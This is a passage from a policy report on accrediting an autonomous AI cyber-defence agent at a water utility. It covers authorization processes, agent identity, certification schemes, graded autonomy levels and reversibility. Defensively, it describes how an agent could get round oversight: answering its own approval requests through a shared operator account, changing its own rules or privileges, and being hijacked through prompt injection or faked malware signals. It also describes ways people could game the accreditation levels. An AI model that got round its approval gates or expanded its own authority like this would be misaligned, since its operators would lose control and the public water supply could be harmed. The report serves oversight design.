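| 3. Implement | Contractors install the controls, write procedures and upload evidence | The package includes the Cedar rules and the approval procedure |
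| 4. Assess | An assessor checks the evidence | Somebody should try to get round the enforcement point |
| 5. Authorize | The official accepts the risk or refuses | A named person accepts that the agent might stop the pumps |
| 6. Monitor | The programme tracks changes and reports on them | Staff report new workstations and new versions of the agent |

Independent contractors can do the assessment in step 4, but only a government official can accept the risk in step 5.

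NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. NIST intends organisations to choose the controls that fit their mission. According to Carroll, authorizing officials often care about a particular subset and rarely write down which, so programmes have to guess. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, with different forms and expectations. Some programmes go "shopping" for an official who asks for less. A manager with a weak case for an autonomous agent would have a strong incentive to do the same.

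The quality of step 4 depends heavily on who carries it out. Carroll found assessments that ranged from a phone call to a physical audit, and reports that assessors routinely ask cloud programmes for irrelevant documents about physical hardware. She expects AI to make this worse, because some of the usual documents are meaningless or impossible to produce for a trained model. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and officials tend to trust a package that looks familiar. If she is right, a machine-checked proof about the pump rule might impress the official less than a completed template, even though the proof is much better evidence.

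At the monitoring step, security operations centres sometimes ask for administrative access to applications they don't fully understand, and Carroll warns that they could then cause the outage they are supposed to prevent. A defensive agent that can isolate workstations and disable accounts always has this kind of access. The people who run the pumps should therefore have a say in the authorization, but Carroll notes that military instructions don't formally recognise a system's operational users in that process.

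### Why an approval does not travel with the product

Authorization under the framework covers the combination of people, processes and technology that serves one mission, so the same software needs a separate authorization when different people use it for a different mission. According to Carroll, programme managers and contractors often wrongly think that an approved software list, a cloud service's provisional approval or another programme's authorization covers their own use.

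This rule makes sense for a hybrid decision chain. Suppose the base's payroll office already has an authorization and runs the same agent behind the same engine. The office has no pumps, so nobody there has checked the `runsPumps` field. Its operators work during the day, so nobody has tested how well a drowsy operator reads an approval request. If the agent wrongly isolates a payroll machine, some people get paid late. An official can accept that risk without accepting the risk that the base loses its water.

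But officials could reuse much of each other's assessment paperwork under an agreement called "reciprocity", though each would still make a separate decision. In the military, reciprocity often fails, and programmes often give up and start again. Carroll gives three reasons for these failures: officials want different controls and documents, they struggle to find and open each other's packages, and they gain little from cooperating.

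Some of the chain's evidence can be reused at other sites. The proofs about Cedar's engine hold at every site that runs the same version, and attack test results carry over if the model, its instructions and its tools are the same. Evidence that every route passes the enforcement point does not carry over, and neither do the check of the asset list or the test of running the pumps by hand. An assessor at the water plant could accept the proofs and attack test results from payroll and spend the time saved on the rest.

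Carroll goes further and recommends that authorization from one military or intelligence official should give immediate fielding rights across the service for defined classes of system that meet published critical controls. AI "red teams" would run continuous automated attacks to catch problems, and an explicit list would exclude high-risk systems such as nuclear command. The proposal would help with ordinary office software. An agent that can disconnect industrial equipment probably belongs on the exclusion list, at least until somebody has inspected the new site, because a red team that attacks the software won't discover that staff can read the chlorine level on only one screen.

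Carroll reports that an application designed for one of the military's pre-approved computing platforms can inherit more than 80% of its required controls. That saves a great deal of work on firewalls, patching and physical security. The base would still have to supply evidence about its own rules, its asset list and the agent's authority. This remaining work could look like a formality when the package is 80% complete on the first day.

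### How long approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no baseline data on how long authorizations usually take, either for the whole process or for any single step. People also measure the time from different starting points. A programme manager counts from the award of the contract, an official from the arrival of a complete package, and a contractor from the day the requirements become clear.

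The closest thing to a measurement in her study is one security firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which had timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. Respondents attributed every timeline longer than a year at least partly to unclear or inaccessible expectations. Twenty projects from one firm can't represent the whole government, and firms are more likely to blame officials than their own paperwork.

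Carroll concludes from practitioners' accounts that first-time applicants lose a disproportionate amount of time to the early steps, before anyone has built or tested a control. She presents this as an indication, not a statistic. It fits the stories of an "ATO in a day", nearly all of which she traces to programmes that already had an official, a platform and automated evidence. A vendor of agentic defence who quotes such a story to a new customer is probably describing a repeat applicant's experience.

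Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a reform has worked or whether a new certificate for hybrid chains has sped up approval. An authorization usually lasts one to three years, and many reformers would prefer continuous authorization, in which monitoring replaces the fixed expiry date.

### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

An official authorizing the agent today would have to decide which of the 1,000 controls matter for it. NIST plans to help with "overlays", which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for one type of system. The project's page is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

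The page lists five proposed overlays:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language-model assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. The page offers no draft of either agent overlay. The predictive overlay might suit the small network that flags suspicious connections at the utility, but the agent that acts on its warnings would come under one of the agent overlays. Until NIST writes those, officials will have to work out the agent's controls themselves, and two officials could reasonably choose different ones.

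### Who is asking?

A policy engine also needs the correct identity of whoever makes each request. The pump rules begin by naming a principal, the agent called "defender", and the engine accepts whatever identity the enforcement point gives it. Suppose somebody lets the agent log in with the duty operator's account to get the system working quickly. When the agent proposes to isolate WS-14, the enforcement point sends the duty operator an approval request. The agent can answer that request itself, and the engine will treat the answer as a valid approval from the operator, even though every rule is correct and the proofs about the rules still hold.

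NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by its identity specialists, describes such sharing as common. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log can then show which actions were the agent's and which were the operator's. At the utility, this would also make the hourly limit on isolations work, because the engine could count the agent's actions separately.

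A separate identity is of little use if others can use the agent's credentials. Many agents carry long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and NIST says people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The defending agent constantly reads logs, so it may come across other systems' keys. NIST recommends short-lived credentials that allow only a narrow set of actions at a particular service. It also mentions techniques that require the sender to prove possession of a secret, so that a stolen token is useless by itself.

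Some of the standards for this already exist. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one service act for a user at another, can delegate limited access to an agent. SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities. A newer specification, AuthZen, defines a common way to query an outside policy engine. Transaction tokens, still in development, would carry the history of a request through a chain of agents, so that each agent could pass on less authority than it received but never more.

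The post also warns that approval fatigue undermines accountability, because when people approve actions by reflex, their clicks no longer establish who was responsible. Attackers already exploit the same weakness by sending someone login prompts until they accept one to make the prompts stop.

The post draws on responses to NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper that asked how organisations might identify agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) announced that it had finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it turned to the systems that manage agents' identities, with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Government practice lags behind this work. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence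 Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Good identity management ensures that the engine checks each agent against that agent's rules, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its own valid credentials.

### Private and voluntary certificates

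A vendor that can't get a Common Criteria certificate for its agent can still get others. They examine quite different things.

| Scheme | What it examines | What the utility would still not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Whether this agent is safe to use |
| AIUC-1 | A supplier's controls, with technical tests of its agent | Whether the agent is safe on the utility's network |
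| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | A supplier's answers about a long list of controls, with outside audit at the higher level | Whether the controls stop a particular attack |
| Milan proposal | The behaviour of one language-model application, with evidence from its whole life cycle | Whether any certification body will adopt it |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 is for information security. An auditor checks that the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. A certified company is more likely to tell its customers when a model changes, which would matter to the utility. But the certificate, like one for ISO/IEC 27001, covers the company's management and not the agent.

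AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the utility's question because it is designed for agents and includes attempts to make them misbehave. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created it, also works on insurance for agents. An insurer loses money when a certified agent fails, which gives it a reason to test properly, but it also earns more when there are more agents to insure. A buyer should ask which attacks the testers used, how long they had, and whether the agent had the same tools and authority as it would at the plant.

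The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, bases its programme on a catalogue of AI controls. At the entry level, suppliers assess themselves and publish the answers. This isn't certification, but it makes suppliers' promises easy to compare, and a false public answer would embarrass the supplier.

The Milan proposal, *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026), is a research paper, not a working scheme. It sorts applications by what the model does in them. The model may answer a person directly, produce something such as code that another component uses, or choose the best action in a situation. The utility's agent is in the last group.

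Their main complaint is that existing methods fix a property in advance, attach a set of tests to it and certify any application that passes. This works for software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output varies, its supplier may hide how it was trained, and even the property's name may be ambiguous. "Robust", for example, can mean that an agent resists malicious inputs or that it gives consistent answers to harmless rewordings, and a certificate for one would not help a buyer who needed the other.

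Bena and colleagues therefore tie each certificate to a stated behaviour of the application. They represent the behaviour as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can connect several points, and use this to decide what evidence to collect. They tried the scheme on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. The approach would suit a hybrid chain, because the behaviour "isolates a pump workstation only after approval" involves the agent, the engine, the operator and the switch together. The utility would struggle to assess the model's original training because, as Bena and colleagues acknowledge, the training data would be too large to examine even if the supplier disclosed it.

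None of the three schemes in use replaces the others, and a vendor may pass all three without anyone having tested its enforcement point by attacking it. The utility could require such a test in the contract.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The category covers components used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity.

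The defending agent may well fall outside the category. Under the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, while a system that monitors water pressure does. A supplier could argue that an agent that hunts for malware is intended solely for cybersecurity. That argument is weaker if the agent can cut off the pumps' controls, and weaker still if the utility relies on the agent to keep malware away from those controls.

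Even a high-risk classification wouldn't require an outside assessor, because for critical infrastructure the Act lets suppliers check their own compliance through internal controls. This is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agent that defends only an army's networks is exempt, but the supplier loses the exemption if it sells the same agent to a civilian utility. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied the rules for this high-risk category from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a supplier should work from the amended text rather than older summaries.

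### Who is competent to assess?

All these schemes depend on someone being able to do the assessment. Assessing a hybrid chain takes at least four skills: reading a formal proof, attacking a language model, testing a network for forgotten routes, and knowing what happens to a water supply when the controls fail. Carroll thinks even the ordinary combination of threat knowledge, software expertise and understanding of the mission is rare in one person and nearly impossible to staff at scale.

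The best recent evidence on the supply of assessors is *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 15 government and industry representatives conducted between August and October 2025. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in defence for assessing technology in general, but called its ability to assess AI "nascent" and "not mature". They reported shortages of expertise, secure computing and data. One said that colleagues saw assurance as making no progress while others hurried to deliver.

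National security agencies seem better placed, having adopted AI earlier and built their own teams when there were few outside firms to hire. One interviewee judged that these agencies generally do assurance well, though the interviewee was also from government. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has published a tool called Bailo that puts each model's record through a technical review and a separate policy review. The utility could divide the work the same way, with one person confirming that the rules do what they state and another confirming that the managers want those rules.

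Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the study is about AI in general, not autonomous cyber defence. But the shortage would probably be worse in a narrower field, where assessors also need to understand attackers.

Several interviewees called outside firms "critical" to defence, but secrecy limits what those firms can see, and police forces tend to return to the same few vetted companies. British police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to run an independent test of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted the work to a private company. That arrangement may have been fine, but a buyer who relies on the laboratory's name should know who did the testing.

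One interviewee hoped for a system in which the government sets the criteria, contractors assess against them, and the government validates the result. Karner and colleagues also recommend certification schemes for the assessors themselves. National accreditation bodies already do something similar for established standards when they recognise certification bodies. They can do so because the standard defines what a competent assessor has to check. No such standard exists for a hybrid chain, so for now the utility would have to look at the assessors' past work and check whether any of them has got an agent to do something its owner believed impossible.

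Carroll would give much of the routine testing to AI red teams that people govern and audit. This would ease the shortage of people who can attack an agent, and automated attackers can keep working all year. She acknowledges that people may trust the results too readily, and that the red teams need limits so that they don't damage the systems they test. At a water plant, for example, an attacking agent with access to the switches would need a policy engine in front of it.

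## What could accreditation levels for agentic defence look like?

Before anyone can assess a defending agent, someone has to decide how much it may do without asking for approval. Several groups have proposed ways to grade that authority, but none is binding. An accreditation level would also tie each grade to the evidence an official should see before accepting the risk.

### What defending agents may do today

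In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues sorted 35 defensive systems and 47 offensive ones by how much each may do without human approval.

| Level | What the system may do | Defensive systems | Offensive systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Make recommendations | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Carry out a whole task with little or no human involvement | 5 | 39 |

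Shahriar and colleagues count 30 of 35 defensive systems (85.7%) that keep an approval gate. Even the systems that can act mostly do lower-risk work, such as sorting alerts or running a predefined repair. Only six of the papers deal with responding to an attack. Shahriar and colleagues explain that fully autonomous response is uncommon because quarantining a machine or cutting a connection can seriously disrupt operations.

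The 85.7% describes systems in research papers, and products may differ. It also follows partly from the definitions, because the researchers counted every system below Level 3 as having a gate, including five that only make recommendations and so have no action to approve. A high level also doesn't always mean a dangerous agent. One Level 3 defensive system works on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), so its mistakes might mislead an analyst but wouldn't disconnect a pump.

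Commercial products have moved quickly. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Three years later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) announced a product that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Containing such a threat usually means locking an account or ending its sessions, which is similar to one of the water utility agent's four actions.

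InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) describes how a group of agents in the 5G core of a large telecoms company cut average detection and response times by 40% and human work by a factor of twelve. Those savings don't measure how much the agents do alone, because agents that only prepared cases for an analyst would also save time. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) offers a reference architecture for "governed, agentic defense", a design for customers to build.

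Governments are more cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on agentic AI with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Read strictly, this advice would keep an agent away from the pumps. But the agencies also call for human approval of high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. They recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures, so a utility could reasonably read the guidance as advice to start small and expand slowly.

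### What the existing proposals grade

*CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned security platform for financial institutions that grades individual actions in three tiers. In the first, agents act alone on reversible matters, such as blocking an address already known to be malicious. In the second, agents pass a case to a human when their confidence falls below a threshold. In the third, agents need explicit approval for severe actions that are hard to reverse. The researchers have not yet validated the platform.

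The second tier is the weak one when a system is under attack, because the confidence comes from the learned component. An attacker who plants convincing signs of malware in a log can make the agent both wrong and confident. A safer rule would require an extra approval when confidence is low, but never waive one because confidence is high.

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) instead grades systems by the consequences of failure. It adapts aviation's five software levels to AI security, from E, where a failure has no effect, to A, where it could cause physical harm or the collapse of a legal or financial system. An assessor ignores the type of attack and its likelihood, and considers only what would happen if the whole AI system failed. This makes the grading quick, and makes it hard to lower a level by giving optimistic probabilities. But because the whole system gets one level, if losing the pump controls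 could hurt someone, everything the utility's agent does is graded A, including opening tickets. Cox leaves the security controls for each level to later work.

Lohn and colleagues suggest two measures, the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. They want policy guidance that resembles the levels for self-driving cars and matches an agent's authority to its proven trustworthiness. The permitted authority might also change with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON alert levels do. Besides good performance, the 23 experts they interviewed wanted operators to be able to redirect or stop the system, reviewers to be able to audit its decisions, and the system to work on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

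Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose that operators write down an "autonomy envelope". This document lists the actions that a system may take by itself, the equipment it must never alter, how long each action may last, and what the system does if its sensors fail. Outside the envelope, a human decides. They give a general rule for handing over:

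```
escalate if  t > T  or  confidence < C  or  risk > R  or  externality > X
```

t is the elapsed time, "externality" is the effect on other organisations, and the capital letters are limits set in advance. The rule is useful because any one of the four conditions triggers it, so high confidence cannot cancel a high risk. For that to hold against an attacker, the policy engine must calculate the risk from records the agent can't edit.

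*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) defines three levels of autonomy (assisted, augmented and fully autonomous) and relates them to an organisation's maturity. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in a live environment. Maturity still matters for accreditation, because a utility with nobody on duty at night can't rely on human approval, even if its policy requires it.

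It may not need an agent for every task either. In *Set of ACR development guidelines*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Ali and Fransen (2025) argue that autonomy is worth its complexity only where conditions vary. Fixed rules work better in a stable, predictable setting.

The proposals lead to quite different grades for the same agent.

| Proposal | Isolating an office workstation | Isolating the pump workstation WS-14 |
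| --- | --- | --- |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Level 2, because the agent as a whole needs approval at critical points | The same |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Tier 1 or 2, depending on how clear the evidence is | Tier 3 |
| Cox | Level A, because the agent as a whole could cause physical harm | The same |
| Lohn and colleagues | More autonomy, because an error does limited damage | Less autonomy |
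| Yazdinejad and colleagues | Inside the envelope, for a limited time | Outside the envelope, so a human decides |

Grading the whole agent is simpler, but it gives the utility no credit for restricting the dangerous actions. Grading each action gives that credit, and a policy engine can enforce the grades because each request already names an action and a target.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below combines these ideas in a new way and is only an illustration. No government or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. One axis is the agent's authority, and the other is the worst consequence of a wrong action. Each cell gives an accreditation level from 1, which requires the least evidence, to 4, which requires the most.

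| Authority | Minor: staff lose time | Serious: a business service stops | Severe: people may be hurt or lose their water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Act reversibly, from a fixed list | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Act irreversibly, with approval | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Act irreversibly, alone | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| Change its own rules | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Advice with severe consequences gets level 2 because a tired operator may follow it without checking. An agent that wipes infected office laptops by itself might get level 4, since the lost work could stop a business service.

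The bottom row has no level because an agent that can change its own rules can give itself every other kind of authority. A rule change that looks minor may later let the agent cut off the pumps, so the consequence column is no longer meaningful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends that agents never modify their own privileges. The agent could still draft a new rule for a human to review, which counts as advice.

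Each level requires its own row of evidence in the next table and all the rows above it.

| Level | Policy | Mediation of actions | Tests of the agent | Rollback | Logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A named manager has read and approved the rules | The agent holds no credentials for actions outside its list | The agent has worked through past alerts from this site | Staff know how to undo each action | The enforcement point records every request, answer and result |
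| 2 | A solver shows that no action outside the list can pass | A tester using the agent's account tries every known way round the enforcement point | Fresh alerts give an error rate, and testers write new attacks for this agent | Actions expire by themselves, and staff have timed the undo | The agent cannot alter the logs |
| 3 | Safety engineers trace accidents back to actions, and a solver checks the resulting rules | Independent testers look for routes that nobody listed | Each action has its own results, with the attackers' effort stated | Staff rehearse the undo on the live network | An outsider can reconstruct a decision from the logs alone |
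| 4 | The rules limit the total harm from repeated actions | The equipment accepts commands only from the enforcement point | The safety argument assumes that an attacker controls the agent | A fallback works without the agent or the network | A separate organisation keeps a copy |

Where an action has no undo, the utility would have to demonstrate a fallback at every level.

In the column on testing the agent, good results count in the agent's favour only up to level 3. At level 4, the utility would have to show that the harm stays tolerable even if every proposal comes from an attacker. Good results would still matter for judging how useful the agent is, since an agent that constantly raises false alarms is a poor defender.

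Where level 4 depends on human approval, the assessor should also test the approvers by having the utility plant bad requests among the real ones, including some in the middle of the night. If operators reject all of 60 planted requests, the 3/n rule supports a claim that they miss fewer than 5% of requests like those.

### What makes an action reversible

The scheme depends heavily on the word "reversible", and a command to undo an action isn't enough to earn it. Reconnecting WS-14 takes one click, but that won't help if a water main has already burst. A practical test is whether staff can undo the action before it does lasting harm:

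```
time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent
```

Suppose the duty operator would notice within 20 minutes that WS-14 had been wrongly isolated, and would need another 10 minutes to restore it. The isolation is irreversible if the pumps can run safely for only 15 minutes without their controls, but reversible if each pump has a local controller that can hold a safe setting for eight hours.

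Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. If firefighters start drawing heavily on the mains, a fixed pump setting might become dangerous within ten minutes. The utility could have the policy engine read the water pressure from a sensor that the agent can't influence, and require approval whenever the pressure is low. The utility won't foresee every such circumstance, so the sensible default is to treat an action as irreversible until somebody has shown otherwise.

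The agent's actions must also leave the operator able to reverse them. If the operator can reconnect machines only from a workstation in the control room, and the agent isolates that workstation first, every later isolation becomes much harder to reverse.

Disclosing information can't be undone, because nobody can make a reader forget it. A ticket that only the utility's own staff can see is harmless advice, but one that shows a password to an outside contractor is an irreversible action. Changing the password would help only if someone noticed the disclosure before the contractor, or an intruder in the contractor's network, used the old one.

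### Four actions, four levels

The utility's managers have to grade each action together with its target.

| Action and target | Authority | Worst consequence | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a ticket that only staff can see | Advise | Minor | 1 |
| Block an outside address for ten minutes | Act reversibly | Serious: a supplier's monitoring stops | 2 |
| Disable an office worker's account for an hour | Act reversibly | Serious: urgent work stops | 2 |
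| Disable the pump software's account, with approval | Act irreversibly, with approval | Severe | 4 |
| Isolate an ordinary office workstation | Act reversibly | Serious | 2 |
| Isolate the workstation that shows the chlorine readings | Act reversibly, if staff can restore it in minutes | Severe | 3 |
| Isolate WS-14, with approval | Act irreversibly, with approval | Severe | 4 |

The same agent therefore holds all four levels at once. Advertising it as "a level 2 agent" would be meaningless, because a level applies to an action on a kind of target at one site. Blackpoint's product shows why the site matters. Wrongly locking an office email account is annoying, but wrongly locking the account that runs the pumps could be dangerous.

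Like the MIL-STD-882E grades, the scheme flags the agent's power to disable the pump software's account without approval. It refuses that authority altogether, because the action is irreversible and the consequence severe. The managers could fix this with one more Cedar rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"disable", resource)
when { resource.servesPumps && !context.approved };
```

A utility that holds several levels still can't assess everything separately, because all the actions pass through the same policy engine and enforcement point and rely on the same asset list. If the agent is allowed to isolate WS-14, those shared parts need level 4 evidence, even when they are handling a ticket. Only the agent's tests and the rollback evidence can differ from action to action. The utility would therefore save more effort by removing the level 4 actions from the agent's list than by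 lowering the level of the minor actions.

Better equipment can also lower the level an action requires. Local controllers on the pumps would make isolating WS-14 reversible, so that action would need only level 3 evidence.

### When approval is too slow

Human approval can take longer than an attack. Yazdinejad and colleagues call this the "governance latency gap". In their example, a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, but authorisation procedures take minutes or longer. Lohn and colleagues argue more generally that agents lose their speed advantage if they have to wait for approval at every step.

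The millisecond case is a better argument for conventional automation than for agents. Barbieri and colleagues' language-model agents needed about a minute to decide, so a similar agent would miss a millisecond deadline even with full authority. A fixed rule could meet the deadline, and engineers can analyse such a rule completely. Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves exclude rule-based isolation from their definition of agentic defence because it involves no discretion.

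The harder cases last from about a minute to an hour, which is long enough for an agent to act but possibly too short for the duty operator to wake up and read the evidence. In these cases, the scheme lets the agent take a reversible step immediately and ask for approval before taking the irreversible one. For WS-14, the agent could immediately cut the workstation's outside connections, which gives the operator some time, and request approval for full isolation.

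Some attacks are slow. Lohn and colleagues note that copying large files takes time, and that attackers may deliberately move slowly to avoid detection. Defenders can sometimes also slow the network down so that people can keep up. But quick detection helps little if nobody acts on it. Russia used a program called HermeticWiper to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Security companies identified it within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later.

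Approving actions in advance changes who is accountable. If the agent isolates an office machine at two in the morning, no person made that decision then. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that responsibility then spreads across designers, vendors and operators until it is hard to assign. Accreditation can prevent some of this, because a named official has signed the list of permitted actions. After a bad isolation, an investigator can check whether the action was on that list. The official is responsible if it was. If the chain did something the list forbids, that points to the vendor or the installer.

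### How people could game the levels

If accreditation levels differ in cost, people have a reason to aim for the cheapest one. Cox cites an estimate that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, and warns that hastily imposing expensive requirements would encourage companies to game them.

This scheme has a loophole. A ten-minute block is reversible, so it needs only level 2 evidence, but an agent that renews it 144 times blocks the address for a whole day, which may do damage that lifting the block can't repair. Grading the longest effect that the rules allow, including renewals, would close the loophole. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let only a human renew an action after its time limit.

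Companies could also produce the right documents without doing the work behind them. Carroll found that officials tend to trust a package that looks familiar, and a table of levels would soon look familiar. Much of the scheme's evidence therefore comes from demonstrations that can visibly fail, such as a timed undo or a tester's attempt to get round the enforcement point. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a careless assessor can still run an easy test.

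For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian guidance recommends approval by several agents, which could become a formality. Two extra agents would be easy to add and would look like independent review, but attacks that work against one model often work against others. In the scheme, a second agent's agreement would therefore not lower the level.

### Do strict limits favour the attacker?

Attackers act without waiting for approval. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is "time to take AI off the leash" so that defenders can detect and fix threats at machine speed. The survey figures partly support this complaint, since 39 of 47 offensive systems act alone but only 5 of 35 defensive ones do. Shahriar and colleagues also describe a test on a live company network of about 8,000 machines, in which a team of attacking agents outperformed nine of ten human professionals.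 The team of agents cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester.

But the two sides face different costs when they make a mistake. An attacking agent that crashes a machine may lose one way into the network, whereas a defending agent that crashes the same machine has done the attacker's work. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, D the damage from waiting for approval if it is, and W the damage from acting if it isn't. Acting at once is better when:

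```
q × D > (1 − q) × W
q > W / (W + D)
```

Suppose that wrongly isolating an office machine does 1 unit of harm, and waiting while real malware spreads from it does 20. The agent should act at once if the alert has more than about a 5% chance of being real. For WS-14, suppose a wrong isolation does 200 units of harm and waiting does 50. The threshold is then 80%. With local controllers on the pumps, a wrong isolation might do only 5 units of harm, and the threshold drops to about 9%.

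These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Aubley is right about many office machines and wrong about unprotected pumps. But the agent can't safely supply q itself, because if an attacker fakes the signs of malware, it may report 95% when the true chance is close to zero. If the agent had wide authority, the attacker could then use it to shut down the utility's equipment quickly.

The DEFCON idea is a compromise that gives the agent more freedom during a serious attack. For this to be safe, a human has to declare the emergency, because otherwise an attacker could trigger it by setting off enough alarms. The extra freedom should only let the agent take a greater number of reversible actions, and it should end automatically unless someone renews it. During an outbreak, the duty operator might raise the limit from three office isolations an hour to thirty, but isolating WS-14 would still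 need approval.

### Effects beyond the utility

An official can accept a risk to the utility's own pumps, but not a risk to its neighbours. Suppose the utility also supplies a town across a national border, and the two networks share a control link. If the agent cuts that link because it carries suspicious traffic, the town may lose water pressure before anyone there knows why.

Yazdinejad and colleagues think international rules are poorly prepared for defending agents. The United Nations' norms for cyberspace concern the deliberate conduct of states, but private companies will run most of these agents. A government that sees its infrastructure fail during a crisis may mistake an agent's automatic containment step for a hostile act, and diplomats will have less time to explain the step if the agent acts quickly.

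Lohn and colleagues avoid much of the problem by defining autonomous cyber defence as action inside the defended network only. That rules out striking back at the computer an attack comes from, which the attacker may have hijacked from a hospital. It doesn't prevent harm through the shared link, because the utility can cause that harm abroad by cutting only its own end.

The scheme could handle this by counting harm to outsiders in the consequence column. Cutting the shared link would then rate as severe, even if the utility's own customers noticed nothing. Yazdinejad and colleagues would also require agents to escalate to a human whenever an action affects another organisation's systems, and would require agreed channels for warning neighbours. The utility and the town could settle in advance which actions either agent may take on the link, and how quickly each must notify the other.

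They would also need to agree on what the words mean. If the utility uses "isolate" to mean closing one port and the town uses it to mean shutting down the whole link, both could sign the same list and expect different things.

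## How long does a certificate stay valid when the system and its attackers change?

An official who accredits the utility's chain accepts the risk of the chain as it stands that day. Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's model with a new version three weeks later. Nobody at the plant has changed anything, and the policy engine still gives the same answer to the same request, but a model the assessor has not tested now reads the logs.

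The utility might not hear that its model has changed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that cloud suppliers may change a model without notice, even though they give their models version numbers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) adds that an organisation's change control won't catch this, because nobody inside the organisation made a change.

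### What each change does to the evidence

| What changes | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Proofs about the engine and rules, the search for bypasses, the asset-list check | Error rates, attack tests, tests of how operators handle requests |
| Prompt | The same | The same |
| Tools | Proofs about the engine | The rules, the hazard analysis, the search for bypasses, all tests of the agent |
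| Policy | Proofs about the engine, the search for bypasses | Solver checks, the managers' review, replays of past requests |
| Network | Proofs about the engine and rules | The asset list, the search for bypasses, fallback tests, some tests of the agent |
| Attacker | Proofs, as far as their assumptions hold | Attack tests, the assumed skill and access of the attacker |

The proofs about the Cedar rules still hold after a model update because they cover every request that any agent could make. The evidence about how carefully operators read requests does not carry over, which is easy to overlook. If the new model proposes five times as many pump isolations, the duty operator has five times as many of those requests to read, and the old test doesn't show how carefully operators read under that workload.

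An update meant for one purpose can also change many other behaviours. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), researchers updated language models for particular subjects, such as medicine and law, then asked 3,000 questions from outside each subject. Ordinary updates changed between 9.1% and 35.2% of the written answers. Some of these changes may be improvements, and some may be noise, since rerunning an unchanged model with a different batch size (the number of questions it processes together) changed about 5% of factual answers. Decisions about refusing unsafe requests changed less often. The medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of them, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% for the control updates.

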